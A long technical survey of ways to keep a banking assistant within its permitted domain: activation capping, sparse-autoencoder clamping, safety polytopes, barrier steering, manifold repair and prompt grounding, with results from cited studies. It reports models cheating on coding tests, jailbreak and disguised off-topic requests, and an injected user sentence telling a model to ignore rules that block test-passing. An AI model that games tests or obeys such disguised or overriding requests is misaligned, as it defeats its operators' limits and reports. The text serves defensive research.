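| Method | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap, τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap, τ = −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition, strength −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Addition of a vector found by optimisation, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Capping disturbed the hidden states less than addition did, as intended, but this did not clearly improve behaviour. A page of written rules did about as well as either method.

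Lower limits did worse. Meek and colleagues set a lower limit on the model's hidden states along a direction for reasoning that cites the written rules. At the best setting, the model still cheated in 10% of runs, compared with 3% when they added the same direction to the hidden states instead.

They argue that capping should still be more robust than a prompt. Most of the prompt's benefit disappeared when they added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. But they didn't try this attack on a capped model, so the comparison is incomplete.

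Thresholds chosen for one kind of text may not suit another. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to everyday-language tasks, the distribution of dot products changed, so they set aside 91 examples to choose new thresholds. The best cap then reduced cheating from 42% to 18%, and the best addition reduced it to 6%, with slightly more garbled answers. A bank that extended its assistant from cards to mortgages would probably have to reset its limits too.

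### Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

Capping needs a direction, and a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations, which in this report's notation are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. To clamp feature j, software takes four steps:

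1. Encode h to get the feature list z.
2. Replace z_j with a chosen value c.
3. Decode the altered list.
4. Add back the difference h − ĥ between the original state and its unedited copy.

Because decoding is linear, everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

h' = h + (c − z_j) d_j,

where d_j is the feature's column. Clamping is therefore steering along d_j with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. If c = 10, a state with z_j = 0 receives 10d_j, a state with z_j = 4 receives 6d_j, and a state with z_j = 14 loses 4d_j. A lower limit of 10 would treat the first two states in the same way but leave the third unchanged.

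Without the fourth step, every state would change, even one whose features all had acceptable values, because the autoencoder's copy is never perfect. But the step also puts back, unedited, whatever the autoencoder failed to copy, which may include information about the forbidden subject.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature at a fixed value to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful prompts, but it also began refusing many harmless ones. The formula suggests why. A refusal feature is normally inactive when a customer asks about a card fee, so clamping it at 10 adds the full 10d_j to the hidden state. A lower limit of 10 would make the same change, so neither method has the selectivity that makes capping attractive.

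An upper limit can be selective. A developer could run several thousand banking queries through the model, record the highest value m_j that each feature reaches, and apply

h' = h − Σ max(0, z_j − m_j) d_j,

with the sum taken over all features. Features for rhyme or the sea would have low maxima, so the edit would suppress them, while states typical of the recorded queries would pass unchanged. This scheme needs examples only of permitted text, which suits a limit that blocks by default. None of the studies in this section tried it, and it would make mistakes. A customer disputing a payment to a poetry bookshop might activate features that no earlier banking query had activated, and the model would lose part of a legitimate question.

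### Capping as a nearest-point projection

A cap is also a projection, but onto a region instead of a subspace. The inequality v · x ≥ τ describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. To find the point in it nearest to h, write the edited state as h + av + w, where w is at right angles to v. The squared distance moved is a² + ‖w‖², and the condition becomes

h · v + a ≥ τ.

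Since w does not appear in the condition, any nonzero w adds distance for no benefit, so w = 0. The smallest a that meets the condition is zero if h already lies in the half-space and τ − h · v if it does not. The nearest point is therefore

h' = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v,

which is Lu and colleagues' rule in another form. No smaller edit could satisfy the limit.

A half-space is a loose constraint, though, because it limits a state along only one direction. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the default character, although the demon produced more harmful answers. Distinguishing such roles takes more than one direction. Several half-spaces together enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces, where a state must satisfy every limit at once.

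If the directions are at right angles, software can apply the limits one at a time. Otherwise, applying one limit may undo another. Suppose that BankHelper's states must score at least 5 along a banking direction (1, 0) and at most 4 along an investment direction (0.6, 0.8). The state (2, 5) scores too low on banking, so applying the first limit moves it to (5, 5). Its investment score is then 7, so applying the second limit moves it to (3.2, 2.6), which lowers its banking score to 3.2 and breaks the first limit again. The nearest state to (2, 5) that satisfies both limits is (5, 1.25). Finding it requires minimising the squared distance from (2, 5) subject to both inequalities, a standard problem called a quadratic program.

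### Learning one limit per layer

A linear classifier supplies both the direction and the threshold. The methods described so far took the direction from a difference of averages or from an autoencoder, and found the threshold by a separate search. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) trained a classifier at every layer of three open models, using 30,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The classifiers agreed with the labels on 86% to 90% of held-out comments.

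Each classifier turns a hidden state into a probability that the text is toxic, 1/(1 + exp(w · h)), where w holds the learned weights. The developer picks the highest acceptable probability, p. Requiring the classifier's output to be at most p is the same as requiring

w · h ≥ ln(1/p − 1).

The right-hand side is 2.2 for p = 0.1 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. This is a half-space again, so the smallest edit has the same form as before, except that w need not have length 1:

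h' = h + [ln(1/p − 1) − w · h] w / ‖w‖²,

applied only when the state breaks the limit. If a classifier is undecided, w · h = 0, and with p = 0.1 the edit raises it to 2.2.

Cheng and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts, half of them chosen because they had led to toxic text before. They focused on the prompts that led the unedited model to produce toxic text (25 for Llama 3 8B, and 37 each for Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). A classifier that the method never used scored the new continuations. Lower values of p made the text less toxic, and the researchers, rating it blind, still found it natural. With p = 0.01, Llama did about as well as Meta's instruction-tuned version. Steering by addition often made the models repeat a syllable.

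The paper describes its guarantee as holding "in probability", meaning that each layer's classifier, by construction, assigns every edited state at that layer an estimated toxicity probability of at most p. The proof does not connect this estimate to how often the finished text is toxic. In the experiments, the share of toxic continuations stayed below p only for Mistral.

The rank correlation between the classifiers' scores and the independent scores was also highest for Mistral, at 0.38, compared with 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation that the edits can be no better than the classifiers they rely on.

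### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned many limits together. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), first passes the hidden state through a small encoder, which outputs a list of features f, most of them near zero. A state counts as safe if

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K,

where training chooses the directions φ_k and the thresholds ξ_k. Each inequality is one face, or facet, of the polytope. Writing [a]₊ for the larger of a and 0, the main part of the training loss is

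Σ_safe Σ_k [κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k]₊ + Σ_unsafe [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊.

The first sum penalises a safe example for every facet it crosses or comes within a margin κ of crossing. The second penalises an unsafe example unless it lies beyond one particular facet, z, by at least κ. Text counts as unsafe if it crosses any one facet, so different facets can detect different harms.

Some facets responded to specific kinds of content, even though training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". When Chen and colleagues examined examples about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to sexual content and another to bullying, while many others stayed inactive. A scope limit trained this way might develop separate facets for investment advice and for poetry without anyone naming those subjects.

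As the model generates text, SaP looks for the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies all the inequalities, where size is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. Because the encoder is nonlinear, there is no simple formula for this change, so SaP approximates it with a few steps of gradient descent.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. They trained it on prompts from the three most effective kinds for each model. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

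One comparison by Chen and colleagues supports making small edits instead of refusing. When they used the polytope only to decide whether to reject a request, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63% to 29%, because the polytope wrongly flagged many exam questions. When they used it to edit the hidden states, the score stayed at 63%. Needless small edits evidently did far less damage than needless refusals. But BankHelper has to refuse off-topic requests, so it cannot avoid the damage from false alarms in this way.

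Part of Ministral's improvement under attack may come from incoherent text instead of refusals. SaP often made the model write incoherently when attacked, and incoherent text rarely counts as a successful jailbreak. In a separate comparison, SaP gave Ministral almost no protection without the encoder, when the polytope's facets were placed directly in the space of hidden states. Attacks then succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% with the encoder.

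SaP has no formal guarantee. Its solver stops after a few steps, so the state may not yet satisfy every limit. Chen and colleagues also leave for later work a theory of how well the facets match real safety.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep moving systems such as robots and vehicles inside a safe region. A control barrier function is a score b that is zero or positive where the system is safe. The controller must keep the score's rate of change at or above −αb, where α is a positive constant. For example, if b is a car's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and it must stop at the wall. If the score is negative, the controller must make it rise. Under standard assumptions, a system that starts in the safe region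 and obeys this rule never leaves it.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's hidden state as the moving system and each new token as one time step. Its method, BarrierSteer, replaces SaP's flat facets with barriers whose boundaries can curve, each learned by a small neural network. In training, safe states must score at least zero on every barrier, and unsafe states must score clearly below zero on at least one. Tran and colleagues labelled whole responses, so even the harmless words in a harmful response counted as unsafe.

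The ordinary step from one token to the next is s = h_t − h_{t−1}. BarrierSteer chooses the step u that solves

minimise ‖u − s‖² subject to g · u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0,

where g is the gradient of b, the direction in which the score rises fastest. It then replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. This is a quadratic program with one linear limit, so the answer is once more the nearest point in a half-space:

u = s + max(0, −g · s − αb(h_t)) g / ‖g‖².

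Suppose g has length 1, the score was 1 at the previous token, and the ordinary step would take it to −2. Then g · s = −3. With α = 0.5, the new step has to raise the score by at least 1, so the edit adds 4g and the score ends at about 2. With α = 0.01, the value Tran and colleagues used for their main results, the edit adds 3.02g and the score ends near 1.02.

The rule is weaker when the previous state was already outside the region. If the score was −5 and the ordinary step raises it to −4, α = 0.01 requires a rise of only 0.04, which the ordinary step already exceeds. The software therefore makes no correction and the state remains outside, whereas a cap would have moved it to the boundary at once.

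To apply several barriers together, BarrierSteer merges them into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k),

where κ here sets how sharp the merger is. B never exceeds the lowest individual score, so B ≥ 0 ensures that every barrier is satisfied. For scores of 1 and 2, B is 0.69 when κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 when κ = 100.

Tran and colleagues trained barriers on jailbreak attempts for 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. They also tested the barriers against an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model and was not used in training. Each cell gives the percentage for the unprotected model, SaP and BarrierSteer.

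| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 28 / 33 / 32 | 74 / 74 / 74 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 20 / 16 / 21 | 64 / 65 / 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 42 / 39 / 43 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 28 / 29 / 29 | 25 / 13 / 13 |

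BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks. Results against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent for Llama 2 to poor for Gemma, where they also varied widely between training runs. BarrierSteer also cut Qwen2's mathematics score by about half. The score fell about as much with steering by addition, with deleting a direction, and with BarrierSteer at a tenth of its usual strength, so the loss may have a cause that these methods share.

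On two of the three models that both studies used, SaP did much worse in Tran and colleagues' tests than in Chen and colleagues' own. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues held back some of the attack prompts from training, while Tran and colleagues held back whole kinds of harmful behaviour. The stricter test is closer to BankHelper's situation, since customers will ask about subjects that no training example covered.

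Raising α strengthens the limit but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Qwen2 gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the test prompts without protection, to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. Merged barriers with flat boundaries instead of curved ones still reduced the rate to 2.9%, so most of the benefit did not depend on curvature. A bank could likewise keep separate barriers for investment advice and legal advice, and add or remove them as its rules changed.

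The form of the edit mattered as well as its timing. The defence was much weaker when Tran and colleagues used the barrier only to decide when to add a fixed vector or delete a fixed direction. BarrierSteer computes a new direction for each state. Because it uses a formula, this takes 2.4 milliseconds per edited token, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 solver steps.

For BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues prove that the edit satisfies the barrier condition for B, so a state inside the learned region stays inside and a state outside moves back towards it. Their proof assumes that software can move the hidden state freely from one token to the next. The model actually computes each state afresh from the text so far, so the result applies to one step at a time. They also make the result conditional on the barriers capturing the intended idea of safety, and they do not extend it to the words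 the model writes.

### Matching the region to the domain

All these guarantees apply to a learned region of hidden states, but a bank needs replies that follow its rules. The training examples link the two. For toxicity, people broadly agree on the labels, and large labeled datasets exist. BankHelper has to distinguish describing a fee from advising on a loan, so the bank would have to write its own examples of both.

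The bank would also have to decide what belongs inside the region. If the region contained only banking answers, the model would have no way to decline a request, as with a banking projection. It might be better to label responses instead of questions, as Tran and colleagues do. The bank would mark banking answers and apologies for off-topic requests as permitted, and answers to off-topic requests as forbidden. The permitted state nearest to the beginning of a poem might then be the beginning of an apology, though none of these studies tested this.

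Even with good labels, the guarantee would not cover every disguised request. If the bank trains its barrier only on plain off-topic requests, the barrier may score the hidden states for the disguised poem as permitted at every token. The software would then make no edit, and BankHelper would write the poem without violating the guarantee.

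## The case for steering bounded by reconstruction

Activation capping and BarrierSteer keep their edits small, but neither checks whether ordinary text could have produced the edited state. Advocates of reconstruction-bounded steering consider that check essential. During training, a model's later layers receive only the hidden states that earlier layers compute from text. A strong edit can create a state unlike any of these, which the later layers weren't trained to handle. The model may then repeat itself, write nonsense or change in ways the developer didn't intend. Advocates propose learning what normal states look like, then using that to limit the edit or repair its result.

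"Reconstruction-bounded steering" describes several methods that go by other names, some of which never calculate a reconstruction error. They all use a learned model of the activation manifold, the region of activation space that ordinary text produces. This region is usually curved, so a straight line between two normal states can leave it.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) measure the problem in a simple setting in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one follow the same bell curve. The researchers averaged the hidden states for lists centred on 300 and, separately, for lists centred on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. They then steered hidden states from the 300 lists in a straight line towards the average for the 700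 lists. By the time the predictions centred on 500, their standard deviation had grown well beyond 100. Steering instead along a curve through the average states for lists centred between 300 and 700 kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Sarfati and colleagues' edit was meant to change one property but also changed another. They edited the last layer, so the distortion arose in the final conversion to probabilities. Their experiment therefore doesn't test how later layers process unusual states, and it covers only numbers.

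### A bound on the error

The simplest rule needs only an autoencoder trained on hidden states from ordinary text. The developer measures its reconstruction error, E(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖, on other hidden states from ordinary text and sets a bound ε at a high percentile of those errors, such as the 99th. While the model runs, software computes the steered state h + αv. If E(h + αv) exceeds ε, the software lowers the steering strength α until the error falls within the bound. A conceptor also comes from minimising a reconstruction error, but it filters every state instead of checking steering edits against a bound.

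As an invented example, suppose hidden states had two entries and ordinary text produced only states near a circle of radius 5 around the origin. A good autoencoder would map each state to the nearest point on the circle, so its error would be the state's distance from the circle. Let ε = 0.5, h = (5, 0) and v = (−5, 5).

| Strength α | Steered state | Error | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
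| 1 | (0, 5) | 0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | (1.5, 3.5) | 1.19 | No |
| 0.4 | (3, 2) | 1.39 | No |
| 0.1 | (4.5, 0.5) | 0.47 | Yes |

A developer who asked for a strength of 0.7 would get about 0.1, while one who asked for 1 would get the full 1. The straight path leaves the circle and then meets it again, so the error doesn't rise steadily with strength.

This rule protects the quality of the text but weakens control. If BankHelper's software steers an off-topic request towards an apology and the bound cuts the strength by six-sevenths, the model will probably answer the request. The developer would need a fallback, such as sending the fixed apology whenever steering strongly enough would exceed the bound. Also, if ε is set at the 99th percentile of errors on ordinary states, one ordinary state in a hundred will exceed it even with α at zero.

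### Repairing the state after the edit

Software can apply the edit in full and then move the result back towards the manifold, instead of weakening the edit. In the illustration, an ideal repair would move (1.5, 3.5) to the nearest point on the circle, about (1.97, 4.60), which is still most of the way along the arc from (5, 0) to (0, 5).

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, published in February 2026, built a repair of this kind. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it on a billion hidden states that Llama models produced from general web text. In training, they mixed each state h with random noise n,

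z = (1 − t)h + tn,

for values of t between 0 and 1, and GLP learned to predict n − h from z and t. To repair a steered state, software takes four steps:

1. Rescale the state so that each entry has the average and variance used in training.
2. Mix it with noise at t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, each using GLP's prediction.
4. Undo the rescaling.

The noise hides fine detail, including whatever made the state abnormal, and GLP fills in detail typical of ordinary states. A larger t allows more correction but preserves less of the original state.

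The repair slightly alters normal states too. When Luo and colleagues applied it to every token of ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction loss rose by 0.05. Replacing the states with an SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.20.

With the repair, the text expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same fluency in all three kinds of steering tested: 500 randomly chosen SAE features, three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to inventing facts) and positive sentiment. Another language model graded both fluency and how strongly the text expressed the concept. The repair helped most when the added vector was at least as long as an average hidden state, which fits the argument that strong edits cause the damage. Larger versions of GLP gave better results on sentiment.

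In one pair of examples with equal fluency scores, the unrepaired model continued the phrase "as a young child," by repeating that it was a very good student. The repaired model, under stronger steering, wrote about a childhood fascination with a story. But the evil persona examples, also matched for fluency, scored only 34 out of 100, so the improvement can start from low fluency.

Readable text can also be useless. Luo and colleagues steered Llama along a feature for proper nouns and significant dates, then asked it to solve a cubic equation. It listed lettered answer options without the repair, but wrote readable prose about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983 when the repair was applied. The second reply would be no more useful to a bank's customer, who might be more likely to believe it.

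### Steering along a curve

A developer who knows the shape of the manifold can steer along it and avoid needing a repair. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) did this for questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers collected hidden states near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions and averaged the states that shared an answer. The seven averages formed a loop in weekday order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

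Straight-line steering from one average h₀ to another h₁ passes through the states (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering passes through

s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

where u₀ and u₁ are the two positions along the curve and s converts a position into a hidden state. In the circle illustration, the halfway point is (2.5, 2.5) on the straight line and about (3.54, 3.54) on the curve.

Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through neighbouring days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answer probabilities strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, they used −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the sets are identical. Across tasks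 on weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total distance was smaller along the curve than along the straight line, by a factor of 2.8 on average. They saw similar behaviour with a grid of arbitrary words and in a small video model of a car in a valley.

Fitting the curve requires labelled answers and their order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an autoencoder that learns the geometry. They trained its encoder to place two hidden states close together if they lead the model to give similar probabilities to the possible answers, and far apart if the probabilities are very different. To steer, they search for the shortest path between two states, as measured by the encoder. The table gives deviation from natural answers on the same four tasks (lower is better). The two studies used different scales, so only figures within a column are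 comparable.

| Task | Possible answers | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight / fitted curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight / fitted curve / learned geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.101 / 0.101 / 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 1.09 / 0.36 | 0.112 / 0.115 / 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 6.95 / 2.42 | 0.026 / 0.023 / 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 13.49 / 5.21 | 0.188 / 0.208 / 0.531 |

The learned geometry gave much more natural paths on the two small tasks and less natural ones on the two larger tasks. It was also better at reaching the intended answer. On the months task, that answer's final probability was 47%, compared with 13% for the other methods. But the learned method replaced all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, while the others edited only a 64-dimensional part, so the comparison favours it. The weekday result also rests on 49 distinct facts, each reworded 21 times.

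Two other findings weaken the case. In Oozeer and colleagues' tests, the fitted curve did only about as well as a straight line, although it had clearly done better in the earlier study. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct states also did no better than a straight line. Training for reconstruction may not be the cause, because this autoencoder worked in the same 64 dimensions, where every version they tried failed.

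All four tasks have one-word answers with a known order, but subjects such as banking and poetry have no such order. It is also unclear what would lie halfway between writing a poem and declining to write one. Wurgaft and colleagues write that abstract concepts, including refusal, and outputs longer than one token still need testing.

### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested a curved method on behaviour and tone. They used kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after taking into account products of a state's entries, such as squares. A straight step in the resulting coordinates corresponds to a curved path through the hidden states. If φ converts a state into these coordinates, φ⁻¹ approximately converts it back, and ẑ is the steering direction, the edit is

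h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))].

The part in square brackets is what the conversion loses. Adding it back serves the same purpose as the last step in clamping an SAE feature.

The researchers compared Curveball with straight-line steering on two small models. The first four rows below give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. The last four give the rise in a language model's rating, out of 100, of free-form replies. Each cell shows the result for straight-line steering, then for Curveball.

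| Behaviour or tone | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 → 47 | 2.9 → 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 → 28 | 2.3 → 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 → 24 | 0.6 → 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 → 17 | 2.1 → 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 → 19.5 | 85 → 100 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 → 26.1 | 61 → 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 → 28.2 | 85 → 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 → 37.9 | 90 → 90 |

Raval and colleagues write in their abstract that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering. It performed better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight free-form comparisons, with one tie. The free-form results are more relevant to BankHelper because it writes free-form replies.

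Curveball doesn't guarantee a normal state either. If an unusual request produces a state far from the learned surface, the bracketed term puts the unusual part back unchanged.

### Training a layer to withstand steering

Steering can have serious side effects even when the text remains fluent. In *STR* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues steered three models to be more willing to accept correction, which also made all three comply with more harmful requests. A fluent harmful answer may come from normal hidden states, in which case a bound on reconstruction error would miss it.

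Yu and colleagues' method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR), changes the part of the model that receives the edit. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the output of a computation instead of its own input. Yu and colleagues replaced part of a single layer with a transcoder and trained it with three goals: steering should still produce the wanted behaviour, responses to harmful requests should stay the same under steering, and the model should behave as before without steering. They then froze the transcoder and fitted an ordinary steering vector inside it.

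The table gives results for a vector found by subtracting averages. The 1,073 harmful requests came from collections the researchers had not used in training. Each cell shows results for the original model without steering, the original model with steering, and the model with STR and steering.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Preference for accepting correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11% / 46% / 14% | 77% / 80% / 80% |
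| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 26% / 14% | 77% / 83% / 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% / 33% / 12% | 73% / 81% / 84% |

STR removed most or all of the side effect and kept most of the intended effect. It works through training and does not check individual edits while the model runs.

A bank could try the same approach, using a steering vector that makes the model decline requests and protecting its answers to banking questions, of which the bank would have plenty of examples. But the replacement layer would then have to let the vector act on requests for poems and block it on questions about card fees, which is the whole task of scoping. The method would come close to fine-tuning the model to stay within its domain.

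### Normal states and permitted states

A reconstruction bound cannot enforce a domain if the autoencoder learned from general text. Such text includes poems, so a good autoencoder also reconstructs the states that poems produce. If banking states lay near (5, 0) on the illustrative circle and poetry states near (−3, 4), both would have an error of zero. A low error shows only that a state is normal for general text, so the bound would allow poetry even if the bank did not.

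A repair can even work against the domain limit. If a steering vector moves a poem's hidden state only part of the way towards an apology, the nearest normal state may be that of another poem, and the repair would move the state back to it. The developer still needs a separate method to detect off-topic requests and steer hard enough towards declining them, because the bound or repair can only help to keep the resulting text readable.

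An obvious response is to train the autoencoder only on banking text. It should then produce larger errors on poems, because it was never trained to reconstruct them. Luo and colleagues suggest a related use of GLP, flagging unusual states by their high loss, but they did not test it.

But an autoencoder may also copy states unlike those it was trained on. A linear one works like a retaining projection, which has no outer limit. In the earlier example, where banking states average (4, 5, 1), it would copy (40, 50, 1) perfectly. A nonlinear autoencoder can learn a tighter region, but its training objective doesn't require it to fail elsewhere. The GLP that Luo and colleagues trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the assistant version, where the repair raised the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.05. This transfer helps with repairs, but similar transfer between subjects would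 weaken a domain limit.

A text's subject may also have little effect on the error. Suppose squared errors on banking text follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A bound at the 99th percentile is then about 135. If poetry raises the average by 10 and leaves the spread unchanged, about 95% of a poem's tokens still fall below the bound. Averaging the error over a long poem might reveal the difference, but only after the model had written the poem.

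A bound on single tokens would also cause many false alarms. If the error on each token of a permitted question had an independent 1% chance of exceeding ε, a 50-token question would have a 39% chance of exceeding it at least once. The true figure would differ because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the bank would probably have to average errors over several tokens or choose a much higher percentile.

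It might work better to compare the errors of two autoencoders, one trained on general text and the other on banking text. An unfamiliar surname in a payment dispute might give an error of 6 from the general autoencoder and 7 from the banking one, because both reconstruct it poorly. A line of verse might give 4 and 9, which would mark it as normal text that is off topic. The bank would need general text as well as plenty of banking text. Five thousand conversations of 400 tokens each would supply two million hidden states, and GLP was trained on 500 times as many.

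Even if a banking autoencoder separated the subjects well, the bank would still have to decide what to do with an off-topic state. Moving it to the nearest banking state could make the model answer a banking question the user hadn't asked. Including apologies in the training data, as suggested for barriers, would not ensure that the edited state led to one. The bank could instead send its fixed apology whenever the reconstruction error was too high, but then the autoencoder would be acting as a detector, and the software would not need to edit the hidden states.

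## The case for prompts, training and output checks

A bank that buys a language model as a service usually cannot edit its hidden states, but it can write instructions and check each reply, and some suppliers also offer fine-tuning. These methods are also easier to inspect. A compliance officer can read a prompt or a log of blocked replies, but would learn little from the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. Prompts and training have also worked better than steering in several direct comparisons.

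### How well written instructions hold

The benchmark that BankHelper comes from mainly tests written instructions. Lei and colleagues gave the system prompts of their 21 assistants to 20 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and six commercial ones. Each assistant received 50 permitted questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions, with each exam question given once plainly and once in disguise. A separate model compared the disguised questions with the originals and judged that over 98% kept the original meaning.

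The paper reports that Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B answered an average of 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and 82.96% of the disguised ones. Its introduction gives 70.72% as the failure rate for disguised questions, but that number is the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

The last column below is the harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal, which Lei and colleagues call the operational safety score.

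| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
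| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |

The best commercial models of 2025 followed their instructions well, which suggests that the failures of open models are not inherent in prompting. Neither size alone nor reasoning before answering explains the differences. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 89, the highest of any open model in the study, while the ordinary version scored 65. But for Qwen3 32B, reasoning lowered the score from 72 to 34.

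Refusal rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Lei and colleagues built their prompts one section at a time. With only the assistant's role and its lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, Mistral Small refused 31% of disguised questions. Adding the next section, which in BankHelper's prompt warns about attempts to override the rules, raised this to 72%, and adding the section with the fixed apology raised it to 84%. Together, the two additions also lowered acceptance of permitted questions from 88% to 78%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same two sections raised refusal of plain questions from 33% to 85%, but refusal of disguised ones only from 0.5% to 5%.

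### Repeating the limit after the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a long disguise weakens the influence of instructions before it. They tried two short additions to the end of the customer's message. P-ground is an instruction to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and decide whether to respond. Q-ground is an instruction to reduce the query to its shortest equivalent and then decide. Ideally, a request for a maritime template field would be reduced to "write a poem about the sea".

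| Model | Score without addition | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 | 77 | 95 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 | 83 | 92 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70 | 89 | 87 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 58 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 92 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 84 | 71 |

With P-ground, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of permitted ones. No published edit to hidden states has improved a domain-limited assistant as much. Part of the improvement may come from the wording of both additions, which requires the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" and so make an explicit decision before it starts to answer.

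The same sentence can also make an assistant refuse questions it should answer. P-ground cut Gemma's acceptance of permitted questions from 74% to 37%, and in Hindi it cut Mistral's from 67% to 19%. A bank would have to test the sentence on its own model and in every language its customers use, but it could do this without access to the model's internals.

### How steering did on the same assistants

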